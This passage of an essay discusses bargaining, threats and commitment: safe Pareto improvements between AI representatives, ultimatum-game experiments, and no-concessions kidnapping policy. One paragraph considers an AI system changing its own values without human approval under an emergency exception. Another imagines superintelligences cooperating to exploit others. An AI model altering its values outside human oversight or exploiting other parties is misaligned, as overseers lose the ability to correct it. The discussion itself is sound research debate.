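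Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, replace that requirement with promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do. In their example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries, and each must decide whether to claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. Each could also claim the whole route, but never would, because that choice is dominated. The remaining game is a form of Chicken. The countries can't simply agree on an outcome if each expects a payoff close to 5, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total.

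Instead, they write their choices on paper and reveal them together. They promised beforehand to turn each pair of choices into a particular lottery over real actions, including some in which both claim the whole route. These outcomes can have a higher total payoff, but the countries wouldn't reach them without the promise. A payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the new one.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the promise |
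|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last case, but their formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve by tossing a coin to decide whether both announce or both send navies. With either figure, they can still fight. Each country has the same reasons to be aggressive as before, but aggression does less damage.

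The method needs unused outcomes, and ordinary Chicken has none. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore add other kinds of promises, such as payments between the players. They tested these on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Altering the representatives' goals produced a safe Pareto improvement in 6.4 percent of the games, and lotteries like the one in the sea-route example did so in 9 percent. Adding payments raised the share to 46.3 percent, although in about 71 percent of those cases only one player could gain. Real disputes aren't random games, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would help.

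A third party can help even in ordinary Chicken. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers write down their choices, and if both write "dare", they both swerve instead of crashing. They get 3 each from swerving but must then pay an outside investor 12 each, so they end up as badly off as if they had crashed. The investor pays them in advance for the right to this money. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers keep that advance payment whatever happens.

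The drivers must not commit to strategies before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a crash more likely. The investor must not influence the drivers' actions, and the drivers must not learn anything about each other from the price. The scheme also assumes that money can make up for any loss, which is easier to accept for a business dispute than for a war.

### A guaranteed minimum

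There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. They then face the disagreement about fairness again, though with less at stake. Payments seem to make such disagreements more common. In games where both players could gain, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that the players preferred different improvements about 63 percent of the time if they could combine lotteries with payments, and about 3 percent of the time if they could only use altered goals.

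*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for agents that act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program bargains as it otherwise would. If this leads to a wasteful outcome, each program announces a set of alternatives it would accept, and they take one that appears in both sets. Each program can adjust its set to the other program, so it doesn't have to concede where it could have got something better.

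They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player has no reason to reject a fallback that gives both sides at least a minimum. A player's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient deal, meaning a deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each would get 3 from its own preferred time and 1 from the other's, and a third time would give both of them 1. If both insist on their favourite, they don't meet and get nothing. With the fallback, they can meet at the third time.

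For the two labs, the minimum is (5, 0). The first lab gets at least five hours in every efficient deal, but one efficient deal gives it all ten, so the second lab's minimum is zero. The result therefore guarantees the first lab the share that the second considered fair, but guarantees the second lab nothing.

The guarantee is more useful to the target in the running example, where the minimum is 0 for the threatener and −4 for the target. When a refuser meets a threatener who has committed unconditionally, the threatener normally gets −2 and the refuser −10. With the fallback, the refuser loses only as much as it would by yielding, and the threatener gains nothing. They could reach these averages with a lottery in which the threatener leaves the target alone half the time, receives the 4 one time in six, and carries out the threat one time in three.

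This relies on strong assumptions. The players choose their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs, and can read the programs exactly. They must also be certain that the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The intuition behind the last assumption is that the fallback shouldn't encourage the other side to bargain harder, because it gives them no more than they would have got by conceding completely.

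### Keeping the fallback from encouraging threats

That intuition may not hold for threats. Without the fallback, the threatener loses 2 when a threat fails, which deters it from threatening. With the fallback, it loses nothing on average, so threatening is worthwhile if there is any chance that the target will yield. A refuser is still safe if it never yields and the threatener knows this, but not if it yields even occasionally. Surrogate goals avoid this problem as long as the threatener loses about as much by carrying out the harmless threat as by carrying out the real one.

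The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises a similar danger. Its agenda credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the objection that DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs offer the fallback too freely, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. The natural fix is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder, but the group still needs to check formally that this works.

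The group considers two definitions of not bargaining harder. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. The second requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that would otherwise have asked for 50 percent might demand 60 from everyone because it expects most counterparts to accept a fallback. It would meet the first definition but not the second. The first definition addresses Clippy's worry, because joining no longer leads to a higher demand. But if the agent met someone who wouldn't join, its higher demand would make a real fight more likely.

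Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap. His original results with Conitzer show that an improvement is better than sending representatives with their ordinary goals, but not that it is better than everything else a player could do, such as sending a representative with instructions to be ruthless. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the starting point.

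The order of commitments may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal first still has something to lose from threats against that goal when it sets its demands. If someone else sets the demands first, expecting the threats to be harmless, they have less reason to be moderate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that early decisions could rule out surrogate goals. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, but then the system could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. The group suggests an exception for this case, but developers might reasonably hesitate to let a system decide when the exception applies.

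The group thinks AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but isn't confident enough to rely on it. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements. So far, its researchers have found the models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given substantial background material, though the researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal.

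## People who reject unfair offers at their own cost

Economists have watched people play the ultimatum game for more than forty years, though nobody has seen superintelligent agents bargain. Usually two strangers play once, anonymously and for real money. A responder who turns down an offer gives up money without gaining a reputation for toughness. If people refuse anyway, they have something like a policy of refusing, even when it can't make them money.

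Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first ultimatum bargaining experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Werner Güth had just become a professor in Cologne when the organisers of a 1977 workshop gave him 1,000 marks to run experiments. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that he wanted the simplest possible model of bargaining, and wanted to avoid the face-to-face talks of many earlier experiments, where looks or friendship could affect the outcome.

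Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* reports an experiment with 21 pairs, in which each proposer offered a responder a share of 4 to 10 marks. Proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

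### How often people refuse

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The rejection rate is low partly because most offers are fairly generous. In industrial societies, responders reject offers below 20 percent about 40 to 60 percent of the time.

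Responders reject low offers often enough to make them a poor choice. A proposer who keeps $8 out of $10 does better than he would by offering half only if more than five in eight responders accept. If only 40 to 60 percent accept, he averages between $3.20 and $4.80. Güth and Kocher likewise report that, given how often people refuse, proposers earn most by offering either half or about 40 percent.

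These figures are close to the acceptance probabilities under Yudkowsky's rule, but individual responders don't seem to choose at random. Most accept everything above some minimum and reject everything below it, and the minimum varies from person to person. Proposers don't know a stranger's minimum, and some people would refuse $2, so responders who would accept $2 often get a better offer. People who yield to threats benefit in the same way when enough of the population refuses.

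Rejection rates also depend on how experimenters ask the question. In some studies responders see an offer and then decide, while in others they state beforehand the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders decided beforehand. The proposer doesn't see the stated minimum, so it can't deter a low offer. People still seem more willing to adopt a policy of refusing low offers than to refuse one they have received. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed over roughly this difference between commitments and acts.

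Rejections also depend more on the share offered than on the dollar amount. Making the sum 48 percent larger reduced rejections only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. At the average sum in these experiments, $37, the extra percentage point gives the responder 37 cents more, while the larger sum gives a responder who receives 40 percent about $7 more.

Responders' rejection rates differed between regions, but proposers' offers did not differ significantly. Asian responders rejected more offers than Americans did, and responders in the eastern United States rejected more than those in the west. Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to explain these differences by how far countries value individualism, accept unequal power, respect authority, trust strangers or approve of competition, but none of these predicted how often people rejected offers.

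### Societies where hardly anyone refuses

Nearly all the early participants were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues therefore ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries (*In Search of Homo Economicus*). The players divided one or two days' wages, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules. The table gives some of the results.

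| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20 percent or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza in a large camp, Tanzania | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |

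The Machiguenga and the Tsimane accepted almost any offer, as people maximizing their own payoff would. The Hadza often rejected offers, especially low ones. The Au and the Gnau rejected offers of more than half the money about as often as unfairly low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position and commits them to repay it whenever the giver chooses. Henrich and colleagues suggest that large offers of the experimenters' money made responders anxious about taking on such obligations.

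These differences are hard to explain if humans have a fixed instinct for refusing unfair offers. Henrich and colleagues think that people likened the strange game to a familiar situation and behaved as they would there. Hadza hunters share meat widely, but many look for ways to avoid doing so and share only because they fear gossip and ostracism. Hadza players made low offers in the game and refused low offers from others.

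Fear of refusal doesn't explain all generosity. Ache responders in Paraguay rejected none of 51 offers, yet 94 percent of Ache proposers offered more than 40 percent. Successful Ache hunters often leave their kill at the edge of the camp and claim to have caught nothing, and others find the meat and share it. In most of the societies studied, proposers offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most. Differences in how much groups gain from working together and how much they rely on markets explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers. Whale hunters in Indonesia, who go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, offered 58 percent on average.

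### When refusing costs a year's income

Most of us might reject an offer of one percent of $10, since refusing costs only ten cents, but few would reject one percent of $10 million. People who can refuse unfair offers only when the sums are small would be unprotected against the demands that matter most.

In early tests, raising the stakes had little effect. Lisa Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999) describes games in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Proposers barely changed their offers, and responders became more willing to accept a given percentage but still rejected some offers.

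That last finding made rejections hard to study, because responders have few unfair offers to reject if proposers stay generous. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) therefore worded the instructions in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* to encourage low offers. Villagers in northeast India played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, equivalent to 1.6 to 1,600 hours of work.

According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), proposers offered a smaller percentage each time the sum to be divided increased. Responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's income.

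So few games were played at the highest stakes that the true rejection rate could be higher than the observed one. If the true rate were one in ten, 24 games would still produce at most one rejection about 29 percent of the time. But the direction of the effect is clear. Andersen and colleagues found that people were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high.

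The willingness to reject unfair offers was strong, but it gave way when the stakes were high enough. Some villagers gave up a share of a month's income to refuse a stranger's offer, so their refusals were probably more than a gesture. When the sum being divided was a year's income, though, proposers risked little by making low offers. If 23 out of 24 responders accept an offer of 20 percent, the proposer keeps about 77 percent of the sum on average, far more than from an equal split.

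Neither the original argument for refusal nor Yudkowsky's rule gives any reason to yield more when the stakes are higher. If all the payoffs grow a thousandfold, the highest safe chance of yielding stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between what the other side could gain and lose. Someone who yields more as the stakes rise gives a threatener a reason to make bigger threats.

### What responders object to

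One explanation of rejection is that people dislike ending up with less than others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave this a simple form in 1999. Suppose a responder receives y and the proposer x, where x is larger. The responder values the outcome at

y − a(x − y),

where a measures how much she minds being behind. If she rejects, both get nothing and the value is zero. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 6a to her, so she rejects it if a is greater than one third.

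The formula can explain most ordinary results, but it fits less well when the stakes are high. Multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 also multiplies the value by 1,000, so a negative value stays negative. Under the formula, someone who rejects $2 out of $10 should also reject $2,000 out of $10,000. The Indian villagers' behaviour suggests that, as the stakes rise, the wish for more money eventually outweighs the dislike of getting less than the other person.

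Other experiments keep the payoffs the same and change how the offer comes about. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) generated some of the offers at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when they were random than when a proposer had chosen them.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose what to offer but varied the alternatives available to them. Responders rejected the same offer at different rates depending on those alternatives. An offer of $2 looks greedy if the proposer could have split the money equally, but much less greedy if he had no fairer option.

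In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. Rejecting $2 out of $10 widens the gap between them from $6 to $8. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that a substantial minority of responders still rejected unfair offers, even when the proposer would never find out.

| Change to the game | What a dislike of being behind predicts | What responders did |
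|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the offer | No change | Accepted unequal offers more often |
| The proposer has different alternatives | No change | Rejected the same offer at different rates |
| The proposer keeps his share after a rejection | Nobody rejects | Some people rejected |

So responders care about more than the final division of the money. They also seem to care about what the proposer meant by the offer, and some would rather get nothing than accept it.

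People who reject unfair offers mostly care about unfairness to themselves. When Güth and Eric van Damme added a third player who received a share but had no say in the division, neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much how little that player got.

What counts as a fair share also depends on the circumstances. Equal splits are common when the money is a gift from the experimenter. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles instead, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the money. Güth and Kocher describe experiments that gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz, which made equal splits less common and led proposers to show a bias in their own favour. Two people with the same general idea of fairness can still clash if each notices the entitlements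 that favour them.

Refusing an unfair offer is less effective when responders compete. In one version of the ultimatum game, several responders each state the lowest offer they will take, and the proposer deals with whoever asks for least. Someone who holds out for half loses the deal to a less demanding rival, and the proposer loses nothing. Proposers in these games kept considerably more than half. When several proposers compete for one responder, she gets nearly everything.

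### Offers that nobody seems to have chosen

If people excuse an unfair offer that the proposer couldn't help making, a greedy proposer can gain by removing his fairer options, or seeming to, before he makes the offer. Suppose he has $10 to divide, and half of responders reject $2 when he chose to offer it, but only a fifth reject it when he had no alternative. A proposer who chooses to keep $8 then averages $4, less than the $5 he would get by splitting the money equally. If he first gets rid of his fairer options, and responders don't hold this against him, he averages $6.40.

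The experiments don't show how far this trick would work. In Falk and colleagues' game, the experimenters decided which options a proposer had, so the responder had no reason to blame him for a missing one. If a proposer discards his fair options in front of the responder, she may reject his offer because he chose to discard them.

Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch ran an ultimatum game in which proposers could remain ignorant of what their offer was worth to the responder. Güth and Kocher report that proposers benefited from this ignorance because responders accepted almost every offer. Responders may have found a low offer less insulting when the proposer didn't know how small it was.

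Responders also mostly accept when they are the ones who lack information. In the Yes-No game, the responder must accept or reject without knowing the offer, so rejecting can't be a reply to an unfair proposal. In the first study of this game, responders said yes, as standard theory predicts. Proposers took advantage by offering less than in the ordinary ultimatum game, though still more than people give when the recipient has no say.

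In a later study of the Yes-No game, a few responders said no. They seem to have refused mainly out of solidarity with other responders, reasoning that someone had to refuse occasionally or proposers would grow greedier. This is close to the deliberate reasoning behind a refusal policy, but it was rare. Most rejections in the ordinary game look more like responses to a particular person's behaviour.

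### Anger as a commitment

When responders in industrial societies get a low offer, many feel an urge to hurt the proposer for being unfair. Experiments that change how long people have to decide support this account. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that responders rejected fewer unfair offers when they had to wait before answering. Matthias Sutter and colleagues found that responders rejected more offers under tight time pressure, although this effect disappeared as people played again. Some studies also found that men with high testosterone and people with low levels of serotonin in their blood platelets are more likely to reject low offers.

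The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that such emotions can be useful because they override calculation. A person who weighs only future consequences has no reason to retaliate once someone has cheated her, so anyone who understands this can cheat her safely. It is more dangerous to cheat someone who is liable to lose her temper. If others can tell that she is like this from her face, voice or reputation, they will treat her better, and she may seldom have to get angry.

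Anger then has the same effect as Schelling's bet with a third party, but without a contract. Like the pride in Schwarz's proposal, it makes a person want to refuse, so she needn't believe that refusing is rational in some special sense.

As a commitment device, though, anger has weaknesses. It fades, so an extortionist can make his demand and wait for the target to calm down. A bet like the house buyer's would still hold the next morning. People can also pretend to be angrier than they are, which makes real anger less convincing. Anger also depends on the other person's apparent motives, so it offers less protection against someone who seems to have no choice.

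Responders rarely choose to delay their answer, even though waiting would probably make them more willing to take the money. This fits the commitment explanation well, since they might not want their anger to fade, but they might also simply be impatient.

### How refusal could spread

In 2000 Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund published a model of how refusal could evolve. Each player's strategy consists of the share they offer as a proposer and the smallest share they accept as a responder. Strategies that earn more spread through offspring or imitation. If players know nothing about each other, the population moves towards low offers and low demands, because a responder who refuses a small amount always gives up that amount. If proposers can learn which offers a responder has accepted before, fair offers and high demands take over.

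In a simplified version of the game, proposers offer either $4 or $1 out of $10. Refusers reject $1 and yielders take it. Most proposers offer $1 if they find out that the responder is a yielder, which happens with probability w, and $4 otherwise.

If all proposers behave like this, a refuser always gets $4. A yielder gets $1 with probability w and $4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3w dollars. Yielders therefore do worse if there is any chance of being found out. If there is no chance, the two do equally well, and yielders can become common by accident. Proposers who offer $1 to everybody then start to do well.

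Such proposers resemble threateners that nothing can deter. If they make up a fraction s of all proposers, a refuser averages 4(1 − s). A yielder averages (1 − s)(4 − 3w) + s, because she takes the dollar that a refuser turns down. Refusers do better when

s < 3w/(1 + 3w).

If proposers identify yielders one time in ten, refusing is an advantage only as long as fewer than about 23 percent of proposers are greedy towards everyone. If they identify yielders one time in three, the limit rises to 50 percent. So refusing can be an advantage even when many proposers are greedy towards everyone, but only where people learn how others have behaved.

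People in a village could get that information from gossip, but laboratory experiments deliberately withhold it. On this account, people who reject $2 from an anonymous stranger have a disposition that served them or their ancestors well elsewhere but loses them money in the experiment, like Parfit's islander with her coconut. The model doesn't specify whether people inherit the disposition through genes or custom, but differences between the Hadza and the Tsimane suggest that custom plays a large part. In an experiment that Güth and Kocher cite, chimpanzees behaved more like the selfish player of economic theory than people do.

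### Confusion, habit and spite

People keep rejecting low offers as they gain experience, which is evidence against some economists' suspicion that they reject offers because they don't understand the game. When Judith Avrahami and colleagues had people play 100 rounds with changing partners, the players quickly settled on equal shares. David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher found, across many experiments, that people accepted low offers less often as they became more experienced. Responders who reject money usually tell interviewers that they wanted something other than as much money as possible, and rarely that they made a mistake.

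More plausibly, people follow habits from ordinary life, where they meet the same people again and a reputation for accepting insults would hurt them. Henrich and colleagues doubt that players literally believe the game will be repeated. But their account, in which people treat the game like something familiar, also implies that rejection is a kind of habit.

Whether people reject unfair offers out of habit or preference hardly matters for the argument about refusal, because the proposer gets nothing either way. It does matter for predicting when people will refuse, since habits may fail in situations unlike the ones that formed them. A player who had never met anything like a take-it-or-leave-it offer might not think to refuse it.

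Spite is a third possibility. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 takes $8 from the proposer, or $4 for each dollar the responder gives up. At an offer of $4, each dollar given up takes only $1.50 from the proposer. Someone who enjoyed harming others would therefore reject mostly low offers, as people do. Güth and Kocher note that the ratio of the proposer's loss to the responder's can strongly affect behaviour.

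Spite alone doesn't explain the other experiments. A spiteful responder would have no reason to spare a proposer whose offer came from a lottery or who had no fairer option, and would gain nothing by rejecting an offer in the impunity game. Some people may well be spiteful, but most seem to want to hurt only proposers they think deserve it.

Nearly everyone accepts offers of 40 to 50 percent, so people reject offers selectively. This supports the idea of refusal, because indiscriminate spite would make people poor partners. People's behavior is fairly close to that of Parfit's trustworthy threat-ignorer, at least when the stakes are modest.

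### Whether AI systems would inherit the disposition

Kokotajlo hopes that AI systems will cope with commitment races, partly because humans have defences like these. He suspects that no simple algorithm can decide well in a world of many different agents who study one another and make commitments. Most people, with their untidy habits, may do better in such a world than an agent following the best theory of rational choice.

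He therefore suggests starting from a wise and virtuous person instead of a theory, and imagining that person without their remaining faults and with plenty of time and good tools. The result is also a way of making decisions, and researchers could try to find and correct its flaws. AI systems could also learn from history. Some cultures let people swear oaths on their own initiative and took away the status of anyone who broke one. The historical record also shows how well different ideas of fairness worked, including between people who didn't share them.

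Wei Dai thinks this gives people too much credit. He says they give in even to empty threats, such as the threat of hell. He also thinks most philosophers seem to share the intuitions behind causal decision theory, under which a target should pay a blackmailer. He sees no reason to expect much better from AI systems that learn from people or defer to them. He imagines a top tier of superintelligences, made by wiser or luckier civilisations, that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else.

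Kokotajlo replied that an AI system that defers to people will be about as competent at this as the people it defers to. He considers this dangerous, and thinks that if AI leads to a really nasty conflict, there is a good chance, perhaps more than half, that it will happen this way. But a system that only learns from people could in principle surpass them. He also compared Dai's top tier to the elites that rule human societies, whose rule is typically not that bad.

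Dai sees two ways to improve the odds. AI safety researchers, whose intuitions about these problems he trusts more than most people's, could influence which people AI systems learn from. Or researchers could work out how philosophical reasoning works, so that an AI system could correct its teachers' mistakes, though he isn't sure what that would involve if decision theory has no simple solution.

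The ultimatum-game results offer some support to both Kokotajlo and Dai. Kokotajlo can point out that ordinary people refuse exploitation without studying any theory, while still accepting nearly every reasonable offer. Dai can point to how much refusals depend on local custom, how readily people accept unfair offers that nobody chose, and how Indian villagers responded when they stood to lose a year's income.

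They agree on one danger, that future threats may be unlike anything people have faced. Kokotajlo expects people to perform worse in the future for this reason. In the Indian experiment, rejections became rare when the stakes rose from a month's income to a year's. An AI system that had copied human behaviour might also give in when the stakes were far larger.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may inherit people's tendency to reject unfair offers. In 2023 Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models play the ultimatum game as various imaginary people, and the more capable models of the time tended to reject low offers, as people do.

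A model's rejection of an unfair offer is weaker evidence than a human player's. The model loses nothing by rejecting, and the ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics. By 2013, a search for it in academic writing returned more than 24,000 results. A model that has learned from even part of this literature can predict what a person would do without having any tendency of its own to refuse. A better test would hide the game inside an unfamiliar negotiation, give the model a goal that refusing would set back, and then vary the stakes and the proposer's alternatives as the human experiments did.

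## No-concessions policies and whether they deter kidnapping

Some governments declare a no-concessions policy, a rule of not paying or yielding to hostage-takers. A government that refuses a kidnapper's demand may lose one of its citizens, a much greater loss than the few dollars a responder usually gives up by refusing an offer in an ultimatum game. Governments usually defend the policy with the incentive argument that kidnappers will stop taking a country's citizens if they gain nothing by it.

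### How the American policy began

The United States didn't arrive at its no-concessions policy by working through that argument. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) describes how the policy came about. He began studying hostage-taking at RAND, a research organisation, in the early 1970s.

When guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the United States held that the host country was responsible for getting him back. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for him, and several other Latin American governments later made similar trades with tacit American approval. In 1970 Uruguay refused to exchange 150 prisoners for an American official, Dan Mitrione, and his kidnappers killed him. The United States had urged Uruguay to try everything, including a ransom, and had considered paying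 one itself, disguised as a reward for information. At the time, American officials worried mainly that Uruguay might leave the problem to them.

In March 1973 members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took hostages at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this at a press conference, President Richard Nixon said of giving in to blackmail that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The kidnappers heard his remarks on the news, and hours later they killed two American diplomats and a Belgian official.

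Nixon's reply to a question about one prisoner became general policy. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) describes the reply as seemingly off the cuff and says the doctrine came about by chance.

The policy has purposes besides deterrence, and it could serve most of them even if it deterred no one. It presses host governments to protect foreign diplomats and denies terrorists money for weapons and further attacks. Releasing prisoners would undermine the courts, and yielding to political demands raises the question of who runs the country. Appearances mattered too. In a private discussion, William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, slammed his fist into his palm as he said the country needed a "masculine policy". Jenkins thinks the main aim has shifted from staying out of direct negotiations to deterring kidnappers, and then to cutting off terrorists' funds.

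### Why a pledge may not survive a kidnapping

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to refusing concessions. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the 1988 model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, and more protection makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a kidnapping with or without concessions.

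When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know how much holding out will hurt it, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. If the hostages are important enough, refusing will be worse for it than yielding, and it will regret its pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Lapan and Sandler work out what happens if the government can go back on its word, whereas Gauthier and Parfit ask whether holding out would be rational.

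Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how large the problem can be. Suppose the government loses 4 by conceding, as the target does in the running example, and loses between 0 and 10 by holding out, with every value equally likely. The government then gives in 60 percent of the time, far more often than the one time in three that makes a threat worthwhile. A penalty of about 2.7 for breaking the pledge would bring this down to one in three. But terrorists who can choose their victim will pick someone whose death would mean a loss of 10 for the government, which would then hold out only if the penalty were more than 6.

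Sandler and Arce suggest that a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty could commit a government to refusing, and the original model also includes damage to its reputation. Voters might also punish a government that concedes. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) investigated this with a survey and two online experiments. Support for refusing was high overall, but it was lower when the benefits of conceding outweighed the drawbacks, and telling people about those benefits reduced it. Public pressure to refuse may therefore be weakest when a government is most tempted to concede.

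Even a no-concessions pledge that everyone believes may not deter kidnapping. Suppose terrorists lose 6 if an attempt fails and gain 1 in publicity from a kidnapping that wins no concessions. If the government is certain to refuse, they will still attempt kidnappings unless more than one attempt in seven fails. If the government always conceded, and they gained 4 from each successful kidnapping, more than two in five attempts would have to fail to deter them. Refusing therefore reduces how much protection a government needs, but it still needs some.

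According to Sandler and Arce, refusal works in the model only if the pledge is credible, the government knows what it will face, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and protection is strong enough to stop attempts from succeeding. They consider all these assumptions doubtful in practice. Some fanatical groups may even gain from a failed attempt, because it creates martyrs.

### Evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping

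In 2012 David Cohen, the American official in charge of cutting off terrorists' funds, said that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they wouldn't receive a ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) set out to test this claim in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*.

One study compared three groups of countries. The first was the United States and the United Kingdom, which advertise their refusal to pay ransoms. The second was the rest of the European Union. The third was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of these ten were also in the second group, so the groups aren't independent.

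For each group, Brandt and colleagues used a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and looks for dates when that rate changed. They then estimated how concessions to terrorists affected the rate. Depending on the group, concessions encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. Concessions raised the median rate by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006, and by 72 percent for the ten paying countries after 2008. The United States and the United Kingdom avoided an estimated 87 percent increase by refusing to make concessions.

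The refusers and the payers differed in degree. The table gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions, according to Jenkins's account of the study.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans slightly more often than for citizens of the ten paying countries. Jenkins suggests that some of these concessions came from other governments and some from secret American deals over hostages in Lebanon. After 2000, kidnappers still won concessions for about one in nine kidnapped Americans. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of yielding less often than about the effects of never yielding.

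Individual cases suggest the same thing. After Brazil traded 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, guerrillas won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss, within about 15 months. In Argentina the government refused to concede, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business* warns that a quick, overgenerous ransom can set off a local kidnapping boom, citing Somali piracy as an example.

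The Argentine guerrillas behaved as if they could tell who would refuse their demands, and targeted those who would yield. The government's no-concessions policy may have protected its own officials, but the guerrillas kidnapped other people instead.

### Evidence from counting hostages

Kidnappers don't seem to take fewer citizens of countries that refuse concessions. Jenkins counted kidnappings between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, and found 356 American victims, 149 British, 143 French and 108 German. Of these four countries, the United States and Britain have the clearest refusal policies and had the most citizens kidnapped.

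*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and concluded that kidnappings mainly result from general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

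*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study of jihadist groups for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reached a similar conclusion. Jenkins quotes its finding that nationality seems to affect what happens to hostages but not who is taken. France, which the media often criticise for paying ransoms, had seen no discernible rise in kidnappings of its citizens.

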